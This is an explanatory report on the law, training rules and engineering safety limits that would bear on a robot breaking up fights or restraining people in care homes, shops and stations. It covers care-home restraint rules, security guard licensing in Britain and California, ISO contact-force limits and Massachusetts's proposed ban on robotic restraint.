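All of these acts come after the first blow, but the Australian rules mostly concern what staff do before it. A behaviour support plan must record the warning signs and triggers of earlier incidents, including pain, boredom and loneliness, and the strategies staff will try instead of restraint. For the man in the corridor, that might mean treating his bad hip, or taking him to the garden before the corridor fills for dinner.

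The prevalence figures give this approach some support. Pillemer and colleagues think memory care units have more aggression largely because they bring many people with dementia into close contact. Residents who could walk were also involved more often than those who could not (18.5% versus 10.6%). Spreading people out at busy times might therefore prevent some fights, though the study did not test this.

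Training staff is another option. Nearly all the Hong Kong care workers whom Yan and colleagues surveyed looked after residents with dementia, and 58.9% thought their training was insufficient. *Resident-to-resident elder mistreatment (R-REM) intervention for direct care staff* (Teresi, Silver and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of training assisted-living staff to deal with aggression between residents. The trial is cluster randomised, meaning that it randomly assigns groups of residents, rather than individual residents, to have trained staff or not. Pillemer and colleagues' figures are the trial's baseline measurements of how common the aggression was, so they cannot show whether the training worked.

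CMS finds no evidence that restraint prevents falls, the traditional reason for using it in care homes, and considers its risks far greater than any benefit. This has little bearing on a five-second hold to stop a punch, but it is a good reason not to let a robot routinely use its emergency power to keep restless people in their seats.

A robot may be most useful in this earlier period. It could notice that the man has started pacing, as he did before the last two incidents, and call a nurse who knows how to calm him. But if the robot monitors residents constantly, they may feel watched and stop moving about, as some do with alarms.

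### Who do the rules expect to be doing the restraining?

The English and Australian rules depend on somebody knowing the resident. In England the carer has to take reasonable steps to find out whether he has capacity, and she can lose her legal protection if she overrides his attorney's decision. In Australia the assessment must come from a practitioner with day-to-day knowledge of him. A robot could meet part of this requirement by recognising his face and looking up his plan. It might do better than a temporary nurse on her first shift, since CMS lists new staff who don't know a resident among the reasons for improper restraint. But the robot could not tell from an existing plan whether he is delirious at that moment.

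Section 5 also refers to what "a person" reasonably believes. A robot's software may estimate a 93% chance that the man will strike again, but it is doubtful that this counts as a belief under the Act. The home's manager formed her beliefs when she chose the robot's settings, and she is asleep at home when the robot has to act.

Australia's exception for reflexive guiding requires a "hands-on technique". A nurse who catches the man's arm and gently turns him away may be covered. If a robot does the same, a regulator might treat the robot as a device and the movement as mechanical restraint, which has no such exception. The home would then need consent or an emergency to justify a movement that nurses make several times a day without paperwork.

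Someone must also monitor the resident during the restraint. The Australian rules require monitoring for distress and changes in mood, and American staff must assess the resident's condition as well as watch him. A robot could send video to a nurse, but she would have to be free to watch it and able to make the robot let go. If she is near enough to do that, she may be able to calm the resident herself.

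Under 42 CFR 483.12, an American nursing home may not employ anyone whom a court has found guilty of abusing or mistreating people, or anyone with such a finding in the state's nurse aide registry. The regulation has no equivalent rule for robots. If a robot breaks a resident's wrist in one home, the regulation doesn't stop another home from buying the same model with the same software.

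## What may security guards do, and how are they trained?

Like a guard outside a nightclub, and unlike most care staff, a robot in a shop or a railway station usually wouldn't know the person it was holding. Guards are the largest group of private workers whose job includes dealing with violence between strangers. In England and California, their uniform gives them almost no special powers, though people often assume it does.

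### The same powers as anyone else

An English security guard who pulls an attacker off his victim relies on section 3 of the *Criminal Law Act 1967*, just as a passer-by would. In *When are police officers entitled to use force?*, the barrister Hirsch (2024) lists this section among the "universal rights to use force", which police officers can also rely on. The Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards across the UK, sets out the physical training for door supervisors (the official name for bouncers) in its *Knowledge and Skills Specification* (2021). It states there that a door supervisor "has the same rights as a private individual and no more."

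The power to arrest is narrower than the power to stop a crime. Under section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a private person in England may arrest someone only for an indictable offence, roughly one serious enough for a jury trial. The arrest must also be necessary, for example to prevent an injury, and it must not be reasonably practicable for a police officer to make it. The shove in the corridor is probably common assault, which normally only magistrates can try. So a guard could use reasonable force to prevent a second shove, but he couldn't use section 24A to hold the man until the police came, though an older power to arrest for a breach of the peace might allow it. A robot that kept gripping an attacker's arm after the danger had passed would raise the same legal problem.

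California's rules lead to a similar result. The state's Bureau of Security and Investigative Services explains in its *Powers to Arrest and Appropriate Use of Force Training Manual* (2023) that a guard has the same power of arrest as any other private person. A guard can arrest someone for a misdemeanor, a less serious crime, only if that person committed or attempted it in the guard's presence. In one example, a guard hears a window break, runs round and finds a group of teenagers, two of whom point at a third and say he did it. The guard can't arrest him. A robot that turned into the corridor just after the shove would know about as much as that guard.

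In California, too, a guard's job is to prevent trouble beforehand, and to observe and report once it has started. In one exercise in the manual, a guard inside a department store sees two people fighting outside a bar across the street. The correct answer is to call the police, if he can do so without leaving his post. According to the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, guards have no general obligation to intervene and can't be held liable for failing to, though a contract may give them wider duties.

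Many British employers are just as cautious. Twelve large firms with about 40,000 licence holders between them answered a survey for the Security Industry Authority's *Consultation on proposed changes to the standards and requirements*. Only a quarter expected guards to intervene physically in retail crime, and most told them to use words or stay out of it. The survey was about shops, where the usual crime is theft, so it doesn't show what those firms would want guards to do if one customer were strangling another.

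Police officers have a duty to enforce the law, and American courts judge their force by the standard of a reasonable officer. This standard comes from the 1989 Supreme Court case *Graham v. Connor*, and its main factors are how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. The Bureau of Security and Investigative Services teaches guards these factors as a guide to reasonable force, but notes that the case itself applies only to police. Immediate threat is the most important factor for guards and the one that applies best to a robot. Escape applies poorly, because a robot whose only purpose is to protect the victim has no reason to chase an attacker who runs away.

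### What a British licence requires

More than 450,000 people hold licences from the Security Industry Authority, and about 365,000 of those are for door supervision. The door supervision course takes 44 hours with self-study or 52 without, and about 16 of those hours cover physical intervention. Someone who trains only as a security guard gets 30 to 38 hours of training, with none on physical intervention. A bodyguard needs 194 hours, which is relevant when a manufacturer presents a robot as a bodyguard.

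Door supervisors have to demonstrate physical skills as well as describe them. Under the Security Industry Authority's 2021 specification, which is still in force, they must show they can evade blows, break free from a grab and stop one person assaulting another. They learn standing holds for one guard and for two, and how to let go safely. The techniques must not rely on pain. The course does not cover ground holds.

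Much of the training concerns breathing. The Security Industry Authority's *Reducing risk in physical intervention*, guidance from December 2024, tells guards to avoid putting pressure on the chest, stomach or neck, and to avoid placing anyone face up or face down on the ground, a bed or a counter. They should also avoid bending a person forward or forcing him against a wall, because either can restrict his breathing. That last rule would exclude leaning on somebody, which is one of the easiest ways for a heavy robot to stop him.

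When several guards restrain a person, one should lead. The leader, or a colleague the leader sends, should stay close to the person's head and keep talking to him. Guards check his airway, breathing and circulation throughout. The Security Industry Authority warns that a person who can speak may still be unable to breathe properly. Its list of emergency signs includes limpness and a sudden change in strength or resistance. If either occurs, guards must let go at once and call an ambulance.

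After guards release someone they have restrained, they must look after anyone who is hurt, preserve evidence, note what witnesses saw, complete a full incident report and tell the ambulance crew how they restrained the person. Trainees must have first aid training before they start the course. Since October 2024, that training has had to cover life-threatening bleeding and how to open an airway, according to the Security Industry Authority's *First aid training requirement for door supervisors and security guards* (2025).

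Until recently, door supervisors could renew their licences without repeating this training. Since April 1, 2025, they and security guards have needed a refresher qualification before each renewal, and bodyguards have needed one since April 1, 2026, according to the Security Industry Authority's *Changes to the training you need for an SIA licence*. The regulator says it requires the refresher because skills such as physical intervention fade and guards pick up informal habits. The refresher also covers searches, terrorism, vulnerable people and drink spiking, topics listed in the Authority's *Knowledge and Skills Specification* (2024) for door supervisors.

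The rules are about to change again, as the regulator proposed new specifications in August 2026 and new qualifications are due later in 2027. The regulator suggested a separate standard for riskier techniques, including ground holds, and asked whether this standard should be voluntary. It decided against proposing compulsory physical training for every security guard, partly because many work in places where they will never need it. The Security Industry Authority's *SIA consults on changes to security licence qualifications* (2026) also proposes making a valid first aid certificate a condition of holding a licence, so that the regulator could act against a guard who lets the certificate lapse.

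One proposed change of wording seems to be a step backwards. The 2021 specification requires guards to explain why they should use physical intervention only as a last resort. The Security Industry Authority's *Draft specification* (2026) replaces "last resort" with "where necessary and appropriate", and "non-aggressive" methods of stopping a fight with "appropriate" ones. The regulator may only have wanted simpler language, and its current guidance still treats force as a last resort. But "last resort" is easier to test in a robot, because an engineer can check whether the robot tried something gentler first, but would have to define "appropriate" before testing for it.

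### California's hours

California has more than 330,000 licensed security officers, nearly four for every sworn police officer, according to the Office of Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas' *Senator Smallwood-Cuevas Releases Statement on Senate Passage of SB 1203*. Before registering, each guard takes a course of about eight hours on arrest and the use of force. Counsel Stack's *California § 7583.7* lists its topics, which include de-escalation, bias, disability, mental illness and practice scenarios that require real-time decisions. Guards must then complete another 32 hours of training within six months, half of it in the first 30 days, and eight hours of review or practice every year (Counsel Stack's *California § 7583.6*).

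| | UK door supervisor | UK security guard | California guard, before the newest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 44–52 hours | 30–38 hours | About 40 hours |
| Time on force | About 16 hours of physical intervention | No physical intervention | About 8 hours on arrest and force |
| Refresher | Course before renewal | Course before renewal | 8 hours a year |

The totals are similar, but a British door supervisor spends about twice as long on physical skills as a Californian guard spends on arrest and force together. The Californian course does include hands-on instruction. Candidates must score 100% on its final exam, but the exam is open-book, they may correct their answers before handing them in, and anyone who fails can study the weak areas and try again. A perfect score shows that a guard can find the rules in a booklet, but it is poor evidence of what he will do when someone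 tries to hit him.

California has changed its training rules for security guards twice in quick succession. Since January 1, 2026, applicants have had to complete the whole course on arrest and the use of force with a single provider, within the six months before they apply. Security companies may teach the course only to their own employees and job applicants, according to the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services' *New Legislation Alert* (2025). Another bill became law on September 30, 2026. It requires 42 hours of initial classroom training in person, eight hours of role-play in de-escalation, and 12 paid hours of refresher training a year, at least four of them spent practising de-escalation, according to CalMatters' *SB 1203* (2026). The initial total hardly rises unless the eight hours of role-play are added to the 42. More importantly, guards will have to practise calming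 people down in front of an instructor.

Britain and California have both had problems with who marks the exam. The British regulator has an enforcement operation against training malpractice, and wants the organisations that award the qualifications to control assessment directly instead of leaving it to training providers. In California, an April 2026 version of the bill would have barred licensed security companies from teaching or certifying the arrest-and-force course from 2028, with an exception for some union agreements (Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1203* (2026)). The largest objector was Allied Universal, a security company. A robot's manufacturer has at least as much reason to want its robot to pass as these companies have to want their trainees to pass, so somebody else should assess the robot.

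### Ladders of force

Instructors often teach force as a graduated scale. California's version starts with a guard's presence and words, then moves through holds and handcuffs to pepper spray, batons and firearms. A second chart matches these options to the other person's behaviour, from compliant to life-threatening.

The usual criticism of such a scale is that people treat it as a fixed sequence of steps. A guard may think he has to try every step in order, and waste time giving warnings while someone is being stabbed. Or he may think that a failed step entitles him to take the next one. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research organisation, criticised such scales as too mechanical in its *Guiding Principles on Use of Force* (2016), and recommended that officers keep reassessing the situation instead. The Bureau of Security and Investigative Services tries to prevent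 this problem with a note that guards need not use the options in order, and should reconsider how much force they are using as soon as they have control.

The second chart mostly grades people by how far they obey, a flaw that matters more for robots. Someone who ignores spoken commands but doesn't resist is "passive non-compliant", and the options listed for him include lifting, carrying and takedowns. That description fits both a deaf man who hasn't heard the guard and an attacker who has stopped and sat down but refuses to talk. The same manual has a review question on how to respond to a passive but non-compliant person. The obvious answer is more commands and communication, and a takedown seems to be one of the wrong answers.

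A human guard can resolve that contradiction with common sense, but a robot programmed directly from the chart would throw people to the ground for not answering. A robot that protects others should respond to the danger to the victim, and disobedience is relevant only if it shows that the danger is continuing. A designer could make the same kind of mistake by treating the six levels of intervention, from watching to separating, as a sequence.

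### Does training change what people do?

The best evidence on de-escalation training comes from the police in Louisville, Kentucky. In *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (2022), Robin Engel and colleagues evaluated ICAT, the Police Executive Research Forum's course. It teaches officers to slow an encounter down, keep their distance and talk, especially with people in crisis who don't have a gun. The department trained its patrol divisions one after another in random order, so the divisions still waiting served as a comparison (a stepped-wedge trial). Training was associated with about 28% fewer incidents of force, 26% fewer injuries to members of the public and 36% fewer injuries to officers.

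These are large effects for a short course, and the fall in officer injuries is good evidence against the worry that hesitation gets officers hurt. But the counts came from the department's own records, so some of the drop could reflect changes in what officers recorded. The trial also covered only one department, and every division eventually received the training, which left no untrained group for measuring how long the effect lasted. An earlier review by Engel and colleagues found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly from outside policing. They tended to show slight to moderate benefits, but nearly all had weak designs.

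It is uncertain whether guards would improve as much, since they have less authority than police and often work alone. For robots, the trial is more useful as evidence about tactics. Fewer people got hurt when officers made more use of time, distance and talk. A robot can be very patient, but it gives up distance as soon as it steps between two people. That is a reason to talk first when nobody is about to be hit, but talking first doesn't help once someone is being kicked on the ground.

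### What would a robot's licence contain?

Neither licensing system covers robots. The Security Industry Authority licenses individuals aged 18 or over, and California registers guards who are somebody's employees. A company that needs a licensed person on the door could therefore put a robot beside him without the robot passing any of the tests he had to pass. If regulators wanted an equivalent for robots, the human rules suggest six requirements:

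- A defined role: a guard's contract and instructions tell him whom and what he is protecting. Some machines already have this in part. The company behind the school drones has ruled out using them in ordinary schoolyard fights, for instance. Unitree has published no such limits for the H2-X.
- A practical examination: an examiner would watch the robot stop a staged assault, hold someone if its role includes holding, and let go. Neither system has a counterpart for robots.
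- Renewal: this has no counterpart either, and a fixed interval would suit robots badly. A guard's skills fade over years, whereas a software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight. It should have to pass again after any update that affects its judgement or its grip.
- Incident reports: in California, a security company must report any physical use of force by its staff to the state within seven business days. The rule refers to the licensee and its officers, partners and employees, so it is doubtful whether it covers a shove by the company's robot. Robots can record far more than a guard remembers, but a log that stays with the manufacturer is not a report.
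- First aid: a robot can call an ambulance, but there is no first aid qualification for robots. Machines that perform chest compressions exist, but a person has to fit them. Until that changes, a robot that holds people needs a trained human close by.
- A named supervisor: the school drones have a commander who decides whether to engage. For a humanoid acting on its own software, no licensing rule requires anyone to fill that position. The British team leader stays near the person's head so that he can see whether the person is breathing, which is much harder to do over a video link.

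## How much contact with people do robot safety standards allow?

No regulator licenses robots to break up fights, but engineers have worked out in some detail how hard a machine may touch a person. They did this mostly for factories, where contact is accidental and the aim is to prevent it or, failing that, keep it brief and gentle. A robot restraining a struggling person, by contrast, makes deliberate contact and has to keep applying strong force.

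### Which standards would apply?

The International Organization for Standardization's main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and covers almost no robot that might step in between people. It excludes robots used for law enforcement, healthcare or lifting people, as well as household products and service robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025). The previous edition already excluded service and medical robots, but Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the new list is much more detailed.

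The standard still matters here because it contains the usual reference limits on how hard a robot may press on someone's body. ISO first published these limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision adopted them unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). ISO (2016) restricts the specification to industrial robots but adds that its principles can be useful elsewhere, so the designer of a care robot can use the limits but is not bound by them.

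The revision also moved away from the idea of a "collaborative robot". A manufacturer can now show only that a particular application is collaborative. By the same logic, nobody could certify a humanoid as safe around people in general. Its maker would have to show that it is safe for each use, such as breaking up a fight in a corridor.

ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is a closer fit. In June 2026, ISO listed the replacement for the 2014 edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The standard takes account of physical contact between people and robots, but it does not cover medical applications, so it might not apply to a robot on a psychiatric ward.

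Humanoids have a further problem, which is that they fall over. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, points out that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. ISO is writing a standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, which was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Even then, ISO intends it only for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop. (A separate project, ISO 25874, would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO had only a working draft of it in April 2026.)

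The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding law and applies from January 2027. It exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", but not a care robot that can also hold people, and probably not a private security robot. Manufacturers will have to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts and consider the psychological stress of interacting with the machine, which is presumably very high for someone it pins down.

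The European rules on AI in machines are unfinished. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the main requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write them. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes.

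It is also unclear whether those requirements would apply to the most important software in a protective robot. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Software that stops the robot's arm before it hits a nurse clearly qualifies. But software that decides which of two men is the attacker arguably controls the robot's ordinary work, so it may not qualify, even though its mistakes could do more damage.

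China may move faster. On December 2, 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the ethics standard would require a user to actively confirm any intimate physical interaction. That rule seems to be aimed at companion robots. If the final wording were broad enough to cover restraint, the rule would forbid a robot from restraining an attacker, because the attacker would not confirm the contact.

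### How fast may a robot touch someone?

The contact limits are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when it started to hurt. For the chest, the limit on sustained force is 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. For contact lasting less than half a second, the limit doubles to 280 N, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

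To turn a force into a speed, ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the part of the person it hits, and the spring is the person's tissue. On contact, the spring shortens until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Zanella and colleagues derive the limit from the energy in the spring at that moment. The collision has by then put ½μv² into the spring, where v is the speed at which the two approached each other and μ, the "reduced mass", combines the mass of the robot (mR) with that of the body part (mH):

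μ = 1 / (1/mR + 1/mH)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, according to the table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). Suppose a 70 kg humanoid, moving as a single block, touches someone's chest. The reduced mass μ is then about 25.5 kg, and with a force limit F of 280 N, the permitted speed is about 0.35 m/s. At a walking speed of roughly 1.3 m/s, the peak force in this model would be about 1,040 N, nearly four times the limit.

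The speed limit depends on the assumption that the robot moves as a single block. ISO/TS 15066 suggests counting half the robot's moving mass plus whatever it is carrying. For an empty-handed 70 kg robot that means 35 kg, which raises the limit to 0.41 m/s. If the robot stands still and reaches out, so that only 5 kg of arm effectively takes part in the collision, the arm may move at 0.84 m/s. The true effective mass changes with the robot's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues report experiments in which the half-the-mass rule was often too cautious but missed hazards in some poses. A humanoid that strides into a gap moves most of its body, so 0.35 to 0.41 m/s is a reasonable range for blocking.

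The formula also leaves out what happens after the force peaks. In the 70 kg example, the robot and the person's chest are both moving at about 0.22 m/s at that point. A push that makes a fit man step back may make a frail one fall and break his hip, even though the robot stayed within the limit.

The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person, so a robot can exceed the limit while standing still. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" if somebody suddenly ran into it, and treat the question as close to philosophical. But this situation is routine for a robot that blocks people, because it stands in the way of someone who wants to get past.

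The robot also can't assume that the person it touches has room to move back. In the corridor example, the shoved man has staggered against a wall. If the robot steps in and hits his chest, he can't recoil, and the spring must absorb all the energy. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating his mass as infinite in such cases and using the limit for sustained contact. That lowers the permitted speed for a 70 kg block to about 0.11 m/s, so the robot should leave a clear gap on the victim's side.

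Pain starts well before injury, so a robot moving at 0.5 m/s will not necessarily injure anybody, and engineers consider pain limits cautious. The limits make sense for a worker who is only standing near a machine, but causing some pain to a man who is beating someone up may not wrong him if it is the only way to stop him. The standards don't distinguish between the two, and a robot that relaxed its limits for attackers would also relax them for anyone it mistook for an attacker. The limits may also be less cautious for the people a care robot would meet, because the volunteers were healthy.

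### How hard may it hold?

A hold lasts much longer than half a second, so the lower limits apply. These limits are far below the forces that people use on each other. For *Technical-tactical behavior analysis of general duty police officers during non-compliant suspect apprehensions*, researchers in Canada put 55 male police officers in a harness and pulled on them with a strap until they had to take a step. The table compares the robot limits with the average force this took.

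| Part of the body | Robot limit, sustained contact | Robot limit, under half a second | Force needed to unbalance an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist and forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 530 N at the wrist, 480 N at the forearm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 430 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 410 N at the shoulder, 290 N at mid-back |

A short tug on the back or shoulder might just stay within the limit for brief contact, but everything else exceeds it. In a separate part of the study, officers took 7.3 seconds on average to bring a resisting actor under control.

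The comparison isn't exact. The officers were fit men, chosen to resemble the typical suspect who resists arrest, and most people would be easier to move. But the researchers told them not to counterbalance too much, so a man who was really fighting would be harder to move. Pulling someone off balance is also different from keeping hold of him. Older studies reviewed in the paper come closer to measuring the force needed for that. One found that officers needed about 340 N to control prison inmates by pushing and pulling. In another, people resisting being handcuffed could exert about 180 N with the left arm and 270 N with the right, both more than the 160 N a robot may apply to a wrist.

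A grip that gives way at 160 N would therefore hold a frail resident but not a strong man. It would work best on the people who are easiest to injure and for whom the pain limits are least certain.

Restraining a patient usually takes four to six people, according to *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment*. Because they share the work, each person can hold one limb and feel when it goes slack. A single robot with two arms has to press harder on fewer places or use its weight.

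Pain limits do not address the risk of asphyxia when a robot uses its weight to hold someone down. Police1's *New study* reports that Mark Kroll's team had 41 officers and recruits kneel on a mannequin lying on a scale. One knee put 55 to 73 pounds (about 240 to 320 N) on the mannequin's back. That exceeds the 210 N robot limit, but Kroll concluded that it does not come close to causing asphyxia. However, a mannequin doesn't struggle or breathe, and Kroll often testifies as an expert witness in police litigation.

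In a different experiment, described by Medical Xpress (2021), Campbell and colleagues loaded restrained volunteers with 35% of their body weight while the volunteers recovered from exhausting exercise. The volume of air left in their lungs after breathing out kept shrinking, which suggests that breathing took increasing effort. For someone who weighs 61 kg, 35% of body weight is about 210 N. A robot could therefore stay within the force limit while leaning on a small, exhausted person's back and still make it harder for them to breathe. The limits are based on when pressure starts to hurt, and they are the same whether the pressure lasts ten seconds or ten minutes.

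Blocking fits the limits much better than holding someone. The robot can slow down before it reaches anyone, then stand still. If a man walks into it, he controls how hard he hits it and can step back to end the contact, which he couldn't do if the robot were holding his wrists. But at 0.35 m/s, the last metre takes nearly three seconds, long enough for several punches. To block within the limits, a robot has to set off early, while it still has little evidence that a fight is coming.

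### When a stop makes things worse

Factory robots respond to most faults with a protective stop, which halts the arm so the worker can step away. A person in the robot's grip can't step away, and many robot arms have brakes that lock when the power fails. A stop that protects a bystander may therefore leave the person being held trapped at whatever force the robot had reached.

Rules for ordinary machines fit this case badly. Under the Machinery Regulation, for example, no "piece held by the machinery" may fall if the power fails. This is plainly right for a gearbox, but the obvious way to comply is a gripper that stays shut, which is hazardous when it is holding a man's forearm.

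Opening the hands at once isn't always safe either. If the robot has pulled an attacker off his victim and the attacker's knees have given way, he will fall when it lets go. Designers can avoid much of this conflict by never letting the robot carry a person's weight. They can then fit hands that spring open when they lose power, and the remaining danger is that the attacker goes free.

A two-legged robot has to balance actively to stay upright, so it can fall if a fault cuts its power. When a 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor falls, it releases about 600 joules, compared with the roughly 4 joules it carries when it touches a chest at 0.35 m/s. If its full weight came to rest on somebody's chest, it would press with nearly 700 N, about five times the limit for sustained contact. The robot can also fall with its power on, because it has to lean forward to push someone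 hard and that person may twist aside.

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks" and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. For a humanoid, these could include opening its hands, stepping back and kneeling down on reserve power. This helps if the main battery dies, but not if the fault is in the computer that keeps the robot balanced, unless a separate controller can take over.

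These problems are a good argument for the low, wide build that Cooney and colleagues considered. A wheeled robot of that shape stays upright when it loses power and still blocks the way. Staff would need to be able to push it aside, however, because a heavy machine that stops in a doorway can trap people with the attacker.

### Padding, weaker joints and letting go

Soft coverings help most with the first impact. Padding acts as a second spring, and if it is as stiff as the chest it touches, it raises the permitted speed of the 70 kg block from 0.35 to about 0.50 m/s. But to walk into a chest at 1.3 m/s and stay under 280 N, the robot would need padding that compresses by about 14 cm. Padding also spreads the force over a larger area, which hurts less but doesn't reduce the total load on the ribs.

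Some skins also detect contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) examined both kinds on robots that work alongside people. A skin that stops the robot at the first touch is useful until the robot has to hold someone. It must then be switched off or set to ignore that person.

Unlike padding, force-limited joints hardly soften the first impact, which depends mainly on how much mass is moving and how fast, but they can cap how hard the robot pushes afterwards. A determined man could shove past a blocking robot that can push on his chest with no more than 140 N, but this may be acceptable if the robot delays him by a few seconds.

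Researchers have also tried to limit a robot's energy directly. In one method that Zanella and colleagues review, the control software draws on a fixed energy budget, called an "energy tank", which the designers set below the amount that could hurt somebody in a collision. Once the budget runs out, the controller can't put more energy into the robot's movements. This suits a moving arm, but a steady squeeze transfers almost no energy because hardly anything moves, so a robot could slowly crush a wrist on a very small budget. Some researchers therefore also track the energy stored in the controller's virtual springs, which reflects how hard the robot is still pressing after the impact.

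Little of this work addresses robots holding an unwilling person. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with recent work emphasising how to avoid collisions, yield on contact and cope with falls and broken parts.

A robot holding a person most needs a reliable way to let go. Engineers could test possible release triggers, such as the person going limp or a timer running out, on instrumented dummies before involving people. An attacker could fake distress to get free. The designer should accept that risk unless the attacker is armed, because the robot can block him again but can't undo a cardiac arrest.

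The Machinery Regulation already contains a rule that could serve as a backup. If a machine has to run with a protective device switched off, its hazardous functions may work only while somebody keeps operating a control. Manufacturers who can't meet this and the related conditions must provide other protection. If this rule were applied to a robot that holds people, a nurse would have to keep pressing a button, and the robot would let go as soon as she released it. On a night shift with no nurse in the corridor, the robot could block people but not hold them. A remote operator could press the button instead, but then the robot would have to let go whenever the connection dropped.

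## Would it be lawful for a robot to restrain someone, and who would answer for it?

In January 2025, Massachusetts state representative Lindsay Sabadosa filed H.1978, a bill that would make it a crime to use a robot to "physically restrain or to attempt to physically restrain another person". Unlike most bills about dangerous robots, which deal only with weapons, it would also apply to an unarmed humanoid that holds an attacker's wrists. State senator Michael Moore filed a companion bill, S.1208, with a similar ban.

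*An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (H.1978, Massachusetts Legislature, 2025) would make knowingly restraining a person with a robot punishable by up to 2½ years in a house of correction (a county jail), a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A repeat offender could get up to ten years in state prison and a fine of up to $15,000. The person restrained could also sue for damages and recover legal fees if the suit succeeded.

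The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors working within their contracts. The attorney general could grant waivers for some other purposes, including education and entertainment. Neither the exemptions nor the waivers would cover a robot that restrains someone to prevent harm in a care home or a railway station. A company could presumably apply for a waiver to have a robot restrain an actor in a performance, but not to have it stop a real attack. The bill also has no exception for consent, so an engineer who wanted to test a robot's grip on willing volunteers might have to present the experiment as education to get a waiver.

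The bill would give police little more freedom to restrain people with robots. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an exception for emergencies with imminent threats, but the bill's text is narrower. It lets officers use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. The exception would cover blowing open a door, but not restraining a person.

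The bill has no explicit exception for protecting a victim. A defendant might still be able to argue defence of another person, which Massachusetts courts accept as a defence to assault and the bill doesn't rule out. But a judge would have to decide whether that defence applies under a ban this broad, and a care home would be unwise to buy a robot on the assumption that it does.

The bill also doesn't define "physically restrain". Holding someone clearly counts. Blocking an open corridor probably doesn't, since the person can turn back, but backing them into a corner might. Separating two people is harder to classify, because it could involve a quick push that leaves a person free to move, or carrying them out of the room, which doesn't.

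The restraint clause applies only to people who use the robot, while the weapons clause also bans making and selling armed robots. A manufacturer could therefore sell a humanoid that can hold people, and the manager who switched that function on would risk prosecution.

On May 20, 2026, the House passed a redraft, H.5444, by 155 votes to 1. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) keeps the restraint offence and its penalties, and still has no exception for protecting a victim. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means on May 21, and it was still there at the end of August. The Massachusetts Legislature listed S.1208 in the same committee at the end of June.

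The Massachusetts Legislature's formal sessions ended on July 31. Mintz had suggested that legislators might add the measure to an economic development bill, but the *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026), from the regional planning agency MAPC, lists nothing on armed robots in the Senate's version. If the measure hasn't passed when the session ends on January 5, 2027, it will lapse, as its previous version did in 2024.

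### Should there be a ban?

Supporters of the Massachusetts bills have talked mostly about weapons. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, helped develop the legislation and argues that makeshift weapons on general-purpose robots threaten public trust in the technology. One of its lawyers, Kelly Peterson, told legislators that people had mounted machine guns on robot dogs and sold robots with flamethrowers, according to *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025). Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts called weaponised robots "an unacceptable threat to our safety and basic rights".

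None of these arguments explains why a robot shouldn't hold someone's arm. Moore's summary of S.1208, on the Massachusetts Legislature's website, doesn't mention restraint. There is still a decent case for the clause, because restraint can kill. A ban is also easy to apply, because police needn't work out who started a fight. Under it, a controlling husband who ordered a robot to keep his wife in the house by force would commit an offence whatever reason he gave.

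California Governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known objection to a strict ban when he vetoed a bill against armed robots that the legislature had unanimously approved in 2024. DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024) quotes his explanation that police sometimes send remotely operated robots to use less-lethal force on armed, barricaded suspects. The robots can drive suspects into the open or protect officers.

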